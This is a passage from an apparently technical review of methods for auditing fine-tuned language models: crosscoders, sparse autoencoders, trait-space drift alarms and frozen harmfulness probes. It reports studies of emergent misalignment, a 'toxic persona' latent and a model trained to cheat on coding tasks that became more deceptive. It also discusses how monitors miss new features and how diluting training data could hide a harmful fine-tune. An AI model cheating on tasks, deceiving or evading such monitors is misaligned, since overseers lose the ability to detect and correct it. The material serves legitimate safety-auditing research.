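More of the shared latents can be active at once, but they can't contribute to this term. The training text also includes answers to ordinary prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tune. Both models process every answer, so the data include passages that show the fine-tune's new behaviour.

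The test used ten models, each with a planted behaviour: believing false facts, hinting at a secret word without saying it, giving harmful advice (which led to emergent misalignment), or preferring cats after training on number sequences. For each model, Kassem and colleagues took the three difference latents with the highest relative norm, read the texts that most activated these latents, and used the latents to steer the model. They found a latent tied to the planted behaviour in all ten models. The method of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on at most five.

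The difference between ten and six is not decisive. The two methods disagree on only four models, all in the same direction, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125 in a sign test. Several of the ten models also have variants of the same behaviour, so the results are not fully independent. Kassem and colleagues report a "false positive" rate of 0 out of 10 for their method, but they use the term for models on which it found nothing useful, which are misses. They note that in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents had any effect, so the others were false positives in the usual sense. They also knew what behaviour they had planted in each model, which makes the right latent easier to recognise.

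Kassem and colleagues included fine-tuning text by default. Outside auditors seldom have this text, but the results were qualitatively the same without it. In a null test on two identical models, no latent stood out. These results make the method look like the most promising crosscoder for comparing a base model with a narrow fine-tune, but nobody has yet shown that it can find a behaviour when researchers don't already know one exists.

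### Comparing two fine-tunes of the same base

Auditors may also need to compare a chat model with a later version of itself. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) studied what changed in Gemma 2 9B after further training with SimPO, a method that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer. Human judges rank the new version higher.

A direct comparison of the two chat models with a BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents specific to either model, and most relative norms were between 0.3 and 0.6. The researchers suspect that SimPO makes only narrow changes. Competition from shared latents could also have hidden those changes, since the ordinary crosscoder is weakest on this kind of pair.

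They then trained two more crosscoders, each comparing one chat model with the common base, and found 113 latents specific to the original chat model and 92 specific to the SimPO version. A language model sorted these latents into categories. They report that SimPO increased safety-related latents by 32.8 per cent and linguistic ones by 43.8 per cent, but these are changes in each category's share of a small total. The published shares fit totals of 112 and 89 latents, slightly below the 113 and 92 found.

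| Category | Share before SimPO | Share after SimPO | Reported change | Number of latents implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 6.25% | 8.99% | +43.8% | 7 before, 8 after |
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% | 18 before, 19 after |
| Specialised capabilities, such as code and mathematics | 28.57% | 23.60% | −17.4% | 32 before, 21 after |
| Error handling and quality control | 6.25% | 4.49% | −28.1% | 7 before, 4 after |

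Each of the two increases thus comes from one additional latent and the smaller total. The two lists also come from separately trained dictionaries, which would differ somewhat even if the chat models were identical. Boughorbel and colleagues' conclusion that SimPO strengthened the model's safety mechanisms needs stronger support, such as results from several seeds or from steering with these latents.

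### Following features through pretraining

A crosscoder can cover more than two models, with an encoder and a decoder for each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses this design to track features across snapshots of a training run. *Crosscoding Through Time* applies crosscoders to pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each.

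The researchers picked checkpoints where the model's grammar or its activations changed sharply. Between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, for example, Pythia went from near chance to above 90 per cent on tests of subject–verb agreement. They then measured how much each latent contributed to the correct answer at each checkpoint. Let

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong word}) - \log p(\text{correct word}).$$

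The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is the increase in $m$ when its strength is set to zero, so a positive value means that the latent supports the correct word. The relative indirect effect is each checkpoint's share of the total:

$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{\lvert \mathrm{IE}_c\rvert}{\sum_{c'}\lvert \mathrm{IE}_{c'}\rvert}.$$

Some latents from the Pythia triplet show how the measure works.

| What the latent fires on | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
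|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the latents that matter most detect particular word pieces, while those that matter most later detect grammatical classes. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, detectors for single languages were gradually replaced by detectors that work across several. In Pythia, new latents kept appearing after 4 billion tokens, although accuracy had stopped improving. An auditor who checked checkpoints only when a benchmark score changed would have missed these latents.

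The relative indirect effect can detect when a feature stays in place but the model starts to use it differently, which decoder norms can't reveal. For refusals, the auditor could replace the right and wrong verbs with the first words of a refusal and of a compliant answer. She would need to keep the signs of the effects, because a latent that supports refusal at one checkpoint and opposes it equally strongly at the next has a share of 0.5 at both, the same as a latent whose role never changed. The shares also don't show the size of the effect, so a latent with almost no influence can score 1. To limit this, the researchers considered only latents above a minimum effect. They estimated the effects from gradients, which is faster than removing each latent in turn but doesn't strictly establish causation.

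Checkpoints that are further apart are harder to compare because the crosscoder's dictionary is less complete. More latents are dead (they never fire), and replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raises the prediction loss by up to about 0.35, compared with less than 0.2 in most cases. The researchers roughly estimate that training on a pair of billion-parameter checkpoints takes 6 hours on a high-end processor, and a triplet takes 12. Scaling the method to many checkpoints of a model with more than 7 billion parameters would be challenging.

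### Attaching later models to a fixed dictionary

An auditor following a long series of releases would rather not retrain and relabel a dictionary for each one. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but the four jointly select which latents are active for each piece of text. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model makes the selection alone, so that the auditor can later run one model without the others.

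The shared dictionary explained 80 per cent of the variation in the models' activations, compared with 83 per cent for a separate SAE per model and 57 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. The activation strengths of its latents were also 1.8 times as correlated between models as those of latents from separate SAEs that were matched after training.

To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze everything they have already trained and fit only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for it, using the original models' selections as a guide. They added the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose base version was among the original four models. The shared dictionary explained 1.006 times as much of the chat model's variation as an SAE trained only for that model, and its latents fired on largely the same texts as before.

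This makes labels easier to reuse but doesn't help much with finding new features. A feature that none of the original models had would have no latent of its own, so it would end up in the reconstruction error or under another latent's label. The average figures could still look excellent, because rare tokens have little effect on them. Ognev and colleagues also found that a latent's role is only partly the same across models. Scores for how latents relate to a model's inputs and outputs had correlations of about 0.5 between models, so an auditor can't assume that suppressing a latent will have the same effect in a new release as in an old one.

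### From candidate latents to evidence

Most designs give the auditor far more candidates from one comparison than she can study. About 4,500 latents were specific to one version of Claude 3 Sonnet, and reading the top examples for all of them would take 150 hours at two minutes per latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using a crosscoder only for screening. They have a language model describe each latent, pick out the descriptions that sound concerning, and test those latents by steering.

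Filtering latents by their descriptions catches a dangerous latent only if its description looks suspicious. In the model that learned to like cats from number sequences, one of the strongest latents Kassem and colleagues found fires on plain digits, so a filter for concerning topics would have discarded it. Another option is to rank latents by how much they close the gap between the two models' outputs, as Minder and colleagues do for groups of latents. This doesn't depend on descriptions, but it would miss a feature that is inactive on the test prompts.

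Steering also needs controls, because adding a large enough vector to a model's activations can change its answers whatever the vector represents. The auditor should compare each candidate's effect with those of random directions of the same length and latents from the middle of the norm distribution. She should also remove the latent and check that the behaviour weakens. In the models with emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues found that adding the main latent to the base model strongly induced harmful answers, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model suppressed them less strongly.

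Even a latent that passes these tests may be a side effect of fine-tuning in general. The auditor could check by training one crosscoder on the base model, the suspect and a few benign fine-tunes. She should first examine latents with a long column only for the suspect, because those with long columns for all the fine-tunes reflect ordinary training. Each added model would require more compute, and no test of this design has yet been published.

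## Measuring fine-tuned models in the base model's coordinates

Each crosscoder needs its own training run, and its latents apply only to the models in that run. An auditor following a single lineage can instead compute a set of directions once on the starting model, run the same prompts through each later checkpoint, and record how far the activations have moved along each direction. This takes less compute and doesn't require fitting a map or matching latents. It assumes that later checkpoints still use the starting model's coordinates, which is more plausible after a short fine-tune than after a long one.

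### Drift along a fixed direction

Let $\bar h^{(k)}$ be the mean activation over the prompts at checkpoint $k$, where checkpoint 0 is the starting model, and let $d$ be a direction of length one. The drift along $d$ is

$$\Delta s^{(k)} = \bar h^{(k)}\cdot d \;-\; \bar h^{(0)}\cdot d.$$

If the mean projection onto the harmfulness direction rises from 4.0 in the base model to 5.5 in the fine-tuned model, the drift is 1.5. A frozen probe computes the same projection for each prompt and compares it to a threshold.

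The auditor can also use the starting model's SAE. She encodes every activation with it and compares the mean strength of each latent $j$ over the $N$ prompts:

$$\Delta_j^{(k)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[z_j\big(h_i^{(k)}\big) - z_j\big(h_i^{(0)}\big)\Big].$$

An auditor who averages activations across prompts before encoding them will lose rare features, because a latent stays at zero until its input passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5, and the input is 10 on one prompt in ten and 0 on the others. Encoding each prompt separately gives a mean strength of 0.5. Averaging the activations first gives an input of 1, so the latent never fires. Projecting onto a direction gives the same mean whether the auditor averages before or after.

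### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a fixed dictionary to study why GPT-4o becomes broadly harmful after training on narrowly bad data. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, because they expected the relevant representations to form during pretraining. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, or on insecure code. They used the same SAE to encode each model's activations on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world.

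The researchers ranked the latents by how much their mean activation had increased, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000. They added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and measured how often its answers became malicious, limiting the strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Ten latents had a strong effect. The strongest was latent #10, which they called the "toxic persona". It fires mostly on the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and also on role-play jailbreaks.

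Steering the original GPT-4o toward this latent produced misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The latent is numbered 10 because it had the tenth-largest increase in activation. None of the nine latents with larger increases made the final list, but one ranked 573rd did. A large increase therefore made a latent worth testing but did not show that it caused the behaviour.

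The toxic persona latent's activation rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was wrong. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive.

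The increase in this one latent perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models across the advice and code models. That result is partly circular, because the ranking that identified the latent used many of the same misaligned models. The latent also covers only some kinds of harm. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not make it less accurate, whereas steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire made it give more false answers.

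An auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have 44 prompts designed to reveal it. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. They had no comparable substitute for the steering step, which requires a known behaviour to measure. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because the misbehaviour was conspicuous and the fine-tuning was brief, and suggest that longer training may require crosscoders.

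### The same analysis on four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, using published SAEs. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice from the same field. Their score for a latent is its mean activation in the harmful fine-tune minus its mean in the benign one,

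$$\Delta_j = \bar z_j^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar z_j^{\,\text{benign}},$$

so changes that any training on medical text would cause should mostly cancel. With one random seed throughout, they could not measure how much the score varies between identical runs.

Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases tracked things unrelated to alignment, such as prompt structure. Among the alignment-related latents, those for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, and those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The researchers read the latents' descriptions, picked 126 candidates across the four models and steered with each. Steering with 25 of them made a benign fine-tuned model give misaligned but coherent answers.

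The strongest latent was one for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3. Steering with it made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful fine-tuning of the same model. Steering with Qwen's strongest latent made only 16 per cent misaligned, less than fine-tuning did in any of the three fields. A single persona direction may therefore explain much of the behaviour in one model but only part of it in another.

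As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered three of the models with 50 random latents from the same pool of 200. The best misalignment rate, averaged over latents, was 0.06 to 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the latents they had chosen by description. A latent's position in the ranking did not predict its steering effect. An auditor who tested only the latents with the largest drift would therefore mostly test irrelevant ones.

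Steering could also reduce misalignment. Subtracting one latent in Gemma 2 lowered the rate to about 1 per cent in all three fields. Strengthening suppressed latents also worked. In Llama, strengthening one for the assistant's description of its role lowered the rate after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. But steering with the latents that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably remove it.

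### Seven traits as an alarm

Steering thousands of latents is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* instead uses seven fixed directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers wrote five system prompts that call for it and five that call for its opposite, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. The trait's direction is the difference between the mean activations for the two sets of prompts, scaled to length one.

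They then fine-tuned chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed. At 13 checkpoints in each run, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations at the last token, and computed the drift along each trait. They divided the seven drift values by the length of the starting model's mean activation to make them comparable across models.

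To turn the seven drifts into an alarm, the researchers had to decide which combinations were dangerous. For each of four calibration datasets, three containing harmful examples and one containing ordinary mathematics problems, they measured how often every checkpoint gave misaligned answers. They then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict this rate from the drifts. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if its measured rate was above 6 per cent, and the alarm went off if its predicted rate was above the same threshold. The measured rate comes from one answer to each of 72 questions, so a checkpoint with five misaligned answers counts as dangerous.

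They tested the alarm on three datasets not used in the calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. These gave 468 checkpoints. The alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and went off for 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). Its AUROC was 0.989.

The overall false-alarm rate is low partly because 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints were easy to classify. They come from the 12 runs on number sequences, which moved the activations very little. The number sequences never made any model dangerous, and these were the only test runs that stayed safe to the end. All five false alarms came from the other 95 safe checkpoints, a rate of about 5 per cent. Those 95 are early checkpoints of runs that later became dangerous, so the five alarms could also be called early warnings.

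Among the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm went off before the behavioural change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was only 0.4 training steps, so the monitor gives little advance notice. It is useful mainly for deciding, with little compute, when to run a full behavioural test.

### Why the amount of drift is not enough

A simpler alarm would go off whenever the activations moved far enough. In the calibration runs, one axis accounted for 78.6 per cent of the variance in drift across the seven traits. Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking.

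Two Llama runs both ended about 0.49 along the axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time, which counts as safe, and the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2 per cent of the time. Their drifts along the seven separate traits also differed, which their position on the axis doesn't capture. For example, if an axis weights two traits equally, drifts of (4, 0) and (2, 2) have the same position on it, but a classifier that uses both numbers can tell them apart.

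The table compares the alarm with versions based on other measurements, each using the best of the prediction methods the researchers tried.

| What the alarm uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms at safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along the main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Drift along one "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Length of the mean shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
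| Latents of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven directions for neutral concepts such as formality and humour missed 36.9 per cent, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent. The choice of traits therefore matters as well as their number. The SAE's poor result is weak evidence about the dictionaries in the persona studies, because this SAE had only 256 latents, was trained on a small sample, and encoded the average activation over all 115 prompts instead of each prompt separately.

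The strongest evidence that the alarm responds to harmful content comes from an experiment on advice about extreme sports. The researchers paired each dangerous answer with a benign answer to the same question, and trained separate copies of every model on the two sets. Training on the dangerous answers led to misalignment rates between 7.4 and 26.4 per cent, compared with at most 0.5 per cent for the benign answers. Benign training moved Llama and Qwen roughly two-thirds as far as dangerous training, but the predicted misalignment was only 21 per cent as high for Llama and 39 per cent as high for Qwen. Across all four models, the alarm missed 6.2 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and went off at 0.9 per cent of safe ones.

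The trait names are less trustworthy than the alarm. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility gave the same decisions on the test data as using all seven traits, and power-seeking contributed least to the predictions. The researchers advise treating the directions as a joint coordinate system, so a decrease along the honesty direction doesn't by itself show that a model has become less honest.

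### When the alarm needs recalibrating

Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, moves activations much faster than LoRA. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps with LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps of full fine-tuning. The researchers also tested the alarm calibrated on LoRA on fully fine-tuned models. Its scores still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold was in the wrong place and missed about 21.5 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints.

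Other changes caused similar or worse problems. Rewording the prompts that define the traits raised the share of missed checkpoints from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent but barely changed AUROC. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, an alarm calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration on the new model, it missed 16.4 per cent. Even recalibration did not give reliable results when a model was already misaligned before fine-tuning, because drift measures distance from the starting model.

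Calibration also needs enough dangerous examples. When the researchers removed harmful advice and extreme sports from the calibration data, the alarm missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. This seriously limits the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, because there may be no earlier dangerous runs to calibrate on.

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, tries to avoid labelled harmful examples. The method subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tune's, passes the difference through the base model's SAE, and removes latents that seem to reflect writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains,

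$$S(x) = \big\lVert \mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{mask}(\mathrm{Enc}(h^{\text{ft}}(x) - h^{\text{base}}(x)))\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

An auditor compares its average over 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts with the average for benign fine-tunes. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this gave an AUROC of 1.000 when only 1 per cent of the training examples were harmful medical advice. The model's answers showed no sign of the harmful data until its share reached 7.5 per cent. Results were less consistent across models, and at 5 per cent harmful data, one of four models had an AUROC below 0.95.

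The method did much worse when Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They found AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73, though they adapted the method themselves, so their implementation may explain part of the gap. Their own method uses weight changes instead of activations. It fits a model's weight changes as a mixture of the average changes in known harmful and harmless fine-tunes, and reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00. Like trait-space monitoring, it needs labelled reference runs, which the first method does not.

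### Following reinforcement learning with one dictionary

These studies all look for harmful training, but in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) use a fixed dictionary to follow a capability. They rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for correct mathematics answers in a required format and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. For each layer they studied, they trained one SAE on activations from the starting model and all later checkpoints, then froze it and measured the drift of every latent.

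This pooled dictionary can learn a feature that appears only during training, which a dictionary trained on the starting model can't do reliably. But the auditor can't train it until she has all the checkpoints. To monitor a run in progress, she has to encode new checkpoints with a dictionary that wasn't trained on them.

The drift was gradual, concentrated in about ten latents, and more than four times as large near the output as in the early layers. The latents that grew stronger fire on arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical expressions. Those that weakened fire on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in a problem. This suggests that training mostly changed how the model presents its answers.

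Steering experiments support that reading. Du and colleagues added the directions of the strengthened latents to the starting model and scored its answers with and without the format requirement.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Uses the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
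| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched the trained model on the score that training had rewarded. Most of the apparent improvement came from putting answers where the grader could detect them. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy counting answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, so a real improvement in mathematics came later and was smaller than the change in format.

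The latents behind the arithmetic were harder to use. Removing a small set of them from a trained model cut its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing formatting latents made almost no difference. But holding the arithmetic latents at a high value in the starting model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from reinforcement learning. These latents stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded during the starting model's. The main drift score uses only the last token of the prompt, so it misses any difference that develops during the answer. An auditor tracking a dangerous capability should therefore also record activations while the model is writing.

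Individual latents drifted somewhat differently under different training methods. Across four reinforcement learning algorithms, the average correlation between the drifts of all latents was 0.42. The same types of latent changed, but an auditor who expects a particular latent to increase could easily miss the same development in another run.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

An auditor can learn a lot about some fine-tunes without a dictionary. For *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. These average differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it.

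They decoded these vectors in two ways. First, they inserted the vector into the model while it processed a simple prompt and checked which tokens it predicted next. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top tokens included words for cooking and science. Second, they added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. Its answers then resembled the fine-tuning data, even when the question only asked for a joke.

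The researchers tested this on 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on false facts, six had emergent misalignment, six had been trained to hide a secret word, and one had been trained to express a love of cats. The researchers gave the decoded tokens and steered answers to GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to each model before guessing the purpose of the fine-tuning. GPT-5 identified the broad topic or purpose for 91 per cent of the models. Without the tokens and steered answers, it did so for only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

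Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with those of the original model. All three models they tested then predicted the fine-tuning text less well, and two predicted ordinary text better. Mixing general text into the training data also weakened the traces, even at one general text for every ten fine-tuning texts. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the fine-tuning topic.

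The researchers therefore doubt that such test models are good stand-ins for ordinary training. In their experiments, broad chat training left little or no trace, and training on a somewhat wider field left weaker traces than narrow training did. Their doubts apply to most of the evidence for fixed coordinates, because the persona studies, trait-space monitoring and the tests of Delta-Crosscoder all relied on narrow fine-tuning, where a constant shift in the activations may make detection unusually easy. There is some evidence against this worry, since the toxic persona latent responded even when 95 per cent of the training answers were correct, but those answers came from the same narrow field as the wrong ones. A developer who wanted to hide a harmful fine-tune could also dilute the training data with general text.

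### What a fixed dictionary misses

A fixed set of directions can only show change along those directions. Vetter and colleagues note that their method finds existing features that have become stronger or weaker, but not features that form during fine-tuning. For example, suppose activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Fine-tuning adds a new feature that changes the activation on some prompt from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 2). The strengths along the dictionary's directions are 3 and 1 both before and after, so the measured drift is zero.

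The new feature does show up in the reconstruction error. The dictionary reconstructs both activations as (3, 1, 0), which is exact for the base model but leaves an error of (0, 0, 2) for the fine-tuned model. The squared error is 4, which is 29 per cent of the fine-tuned activation's squared length of 14.

A new feature can also look like an old one. If the new feature points along (0.6, 0, 0.8) and has strength 2, the activation becomes (4.2, 1, 1.6). The first latent appears to have grown from 3 to 4.2, so an auditor who looked only at drift would conclude that fine-tuning had strengthened a familiar feature. The only sign of the new feature is the remaining error of 1.6.

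Seven trait directions leave a far larger blind spot than a full SAE because they span at most 7 of the 4,096 dimensions in a Llama activation. If a new feature of strength 10 pointed in a random direction, its component in that span would have length about $10\sqrt{7/4096} \approx 0.4$. Trait-space monitoring works on emergent misalignment because the fine-tuning that causes it moves activations along directions the starting model already has. It would be unlikely to detect a new skill unrelated to all seven traits. An SAE with 32,768 latents has enough directions to cover the whole space, but only a few are active at once, so it may still represent an unfamiliar feature badly.

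For this reason, an auditor should track reconstruction error alongside drift. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

In the reinforcement learning study, the fraction of variance the dictionary left unexplained rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, and Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the dictionary still fitted the later checkpoints. But the dictionary missed roughly half the variance from the start, so their finding that the drift was small covers only the half it captured. The average can also hide a large change on a few prompts. If one prompt in a hundred had caused the whole rise of 0.018, the squared error on that prompt would have grown by 1.8 times the average variance.

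Comparing errors prompt by prompt avoids this, and their direction is informative as well as their size. For each prompt, the auditor can subtract the base model's error vector from the fine-tune's:

$$e_i = \big(h_i^{\text{ft}} - \hat h_i^{\text{ft}}\big) - \big(h_i^{\text{base}} - \hat h_i^{\text{base}}\big).$$

In the first example this gives (0, 0, 2), which is exactly the new feature. Real dictionaries are noisier, and benign fine-tuning also increases the error somewhat, so she needs the same measurement from a few benign runs. If the vectors for many harmful prompts point the same way in the suspect model but not in the benign ones, their average is a candidate for a new direction, which she can test by steering. A feature that none of her prompts activate will not appear in either the drift or the error.

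## Reusing a safety probe on a later model

An auditor with a single question and little compute may not need a dictionary. She can freeze the harmfulness probe she trained on Llama-3.1-8B and apply it to each new release. A probe has no reconstruction error that would show when it stops working, so she has to test it by running labelled prompts through the new model. Several studies from 2026 ran this test, first on successors of the same base model and then on unrelated models.

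### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos trained harmfulness probes on four base models and applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's own chat model. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words. One asks how to kill a Python process, and another asks how to kill a person. Each test used kinds of request that were not in the probe's training data. Moving to a successor changed the AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

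Over the same step, the safety direction, which runs from the mean safe activation to the mean unsafe one, turned by 17 to 35 degrees. To see how much a turn of that size should cost, suppose a probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, with means $d'$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt2$, so

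$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. As with any feature, a turn by $\theta$ shrinks the distance between the means along the probe to $\cos\theta$ of its former size. If the activations form two round clouds, their width stays the same, so the probe keeps a share $\cos\theta$ of the separation $d'$.

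In the distilled version of Qwen2.5-14B the angle is 31.2 degrees, which gives a share of 0.86. A probe trained on that model reaches an AUROC of 0.923, or $d' = 2.02$. Keeping 86 per cent of that $d'$ leaves 1.72, an AUROC of 0.889, so even the full predicted loss would lower the AUROC by only 0.034. The transferred probe did better than predicted, with an AUROC of 0.903 and $d' = 1.84$.

| Base model | AUROC on the base | Same probe on the distilled model | Distilled model's own probe | Angle | Share predicted by cos θ | Share kept |
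|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 |

(Tsatsos computed the last column separately for each group of test prompts and then averaged, so it differs slightly from what the AUROCs in the table give.)

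The probes may have kept more than the cosine predicts because part of the turn was at right angles to their weights. Suppose the difference between unsafe and safe prompts goes from (2, 0) in the base model to (2, 1.15) in the successor. The direction turns by 30 degrees, but a probe along the first axis still measures a difference of 2 and misses only what a new probe could gain from the second axis. The evidence for this explanation is weak, with four models and a p-value of 0.035. For the chat models, the share kept was above the cosine in two families and below it in the other two.

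The angle alone shouldn't alarm an auditor. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated most of them by similar amounts. Across the eight successors, the angle didn't predict the change in AUROC.

Comparing a probe's score on the successor with its score on the base makes the transfer look better than it is, because the successors are easier to classify. In all eight cases, a probe trained on the successor did better than the original probe had done on the base. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found the same for truthfulness in OLMo-3, where post-training lowered the probe's error however many labels it had. The transferred probes all scored slightly lower than the successors' own probes, by between 0.006 and 0.033.

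### Where in training the direction moves

The developer of the OLMo models publishes a checkpoint after each stage of training, so it is possible to see when the probe direction changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on these models to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Between the base model and its post-trained versions, the probe direction differed by 44 degrees at 7 billion parameters (cosine 0.72) and 34 degrees at 32 billion (cosine 0.83). Among the three post-trained versions, it differed by less than 4 degrees (cosine at least 0.998).

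*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar jump in OLMo-2-7B. A probe for information the model had to track rose in accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 at the first stage of post-training, then levelled off. Tsatsos also found that checkpoints trained with reinforcement learning alone had almost the same activations as the base model, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos warns that this result doesn't establish whether probes survive reinforcement learning in general, because these models barely changed.

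If this pattern is typical, an auditor who expects a series of chat releases would do better to train her probe on the first one than on the base model.

### When a frozen probe goes stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got much less encouraging results after freezing probes for four properties on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and then updating the models in twelve ways. After quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, only 1 to 3 per cent of probes lost 0.05 or more of AUROC, compared with 43 to 54 per cent after fine-tuning with LoRA or its variants.

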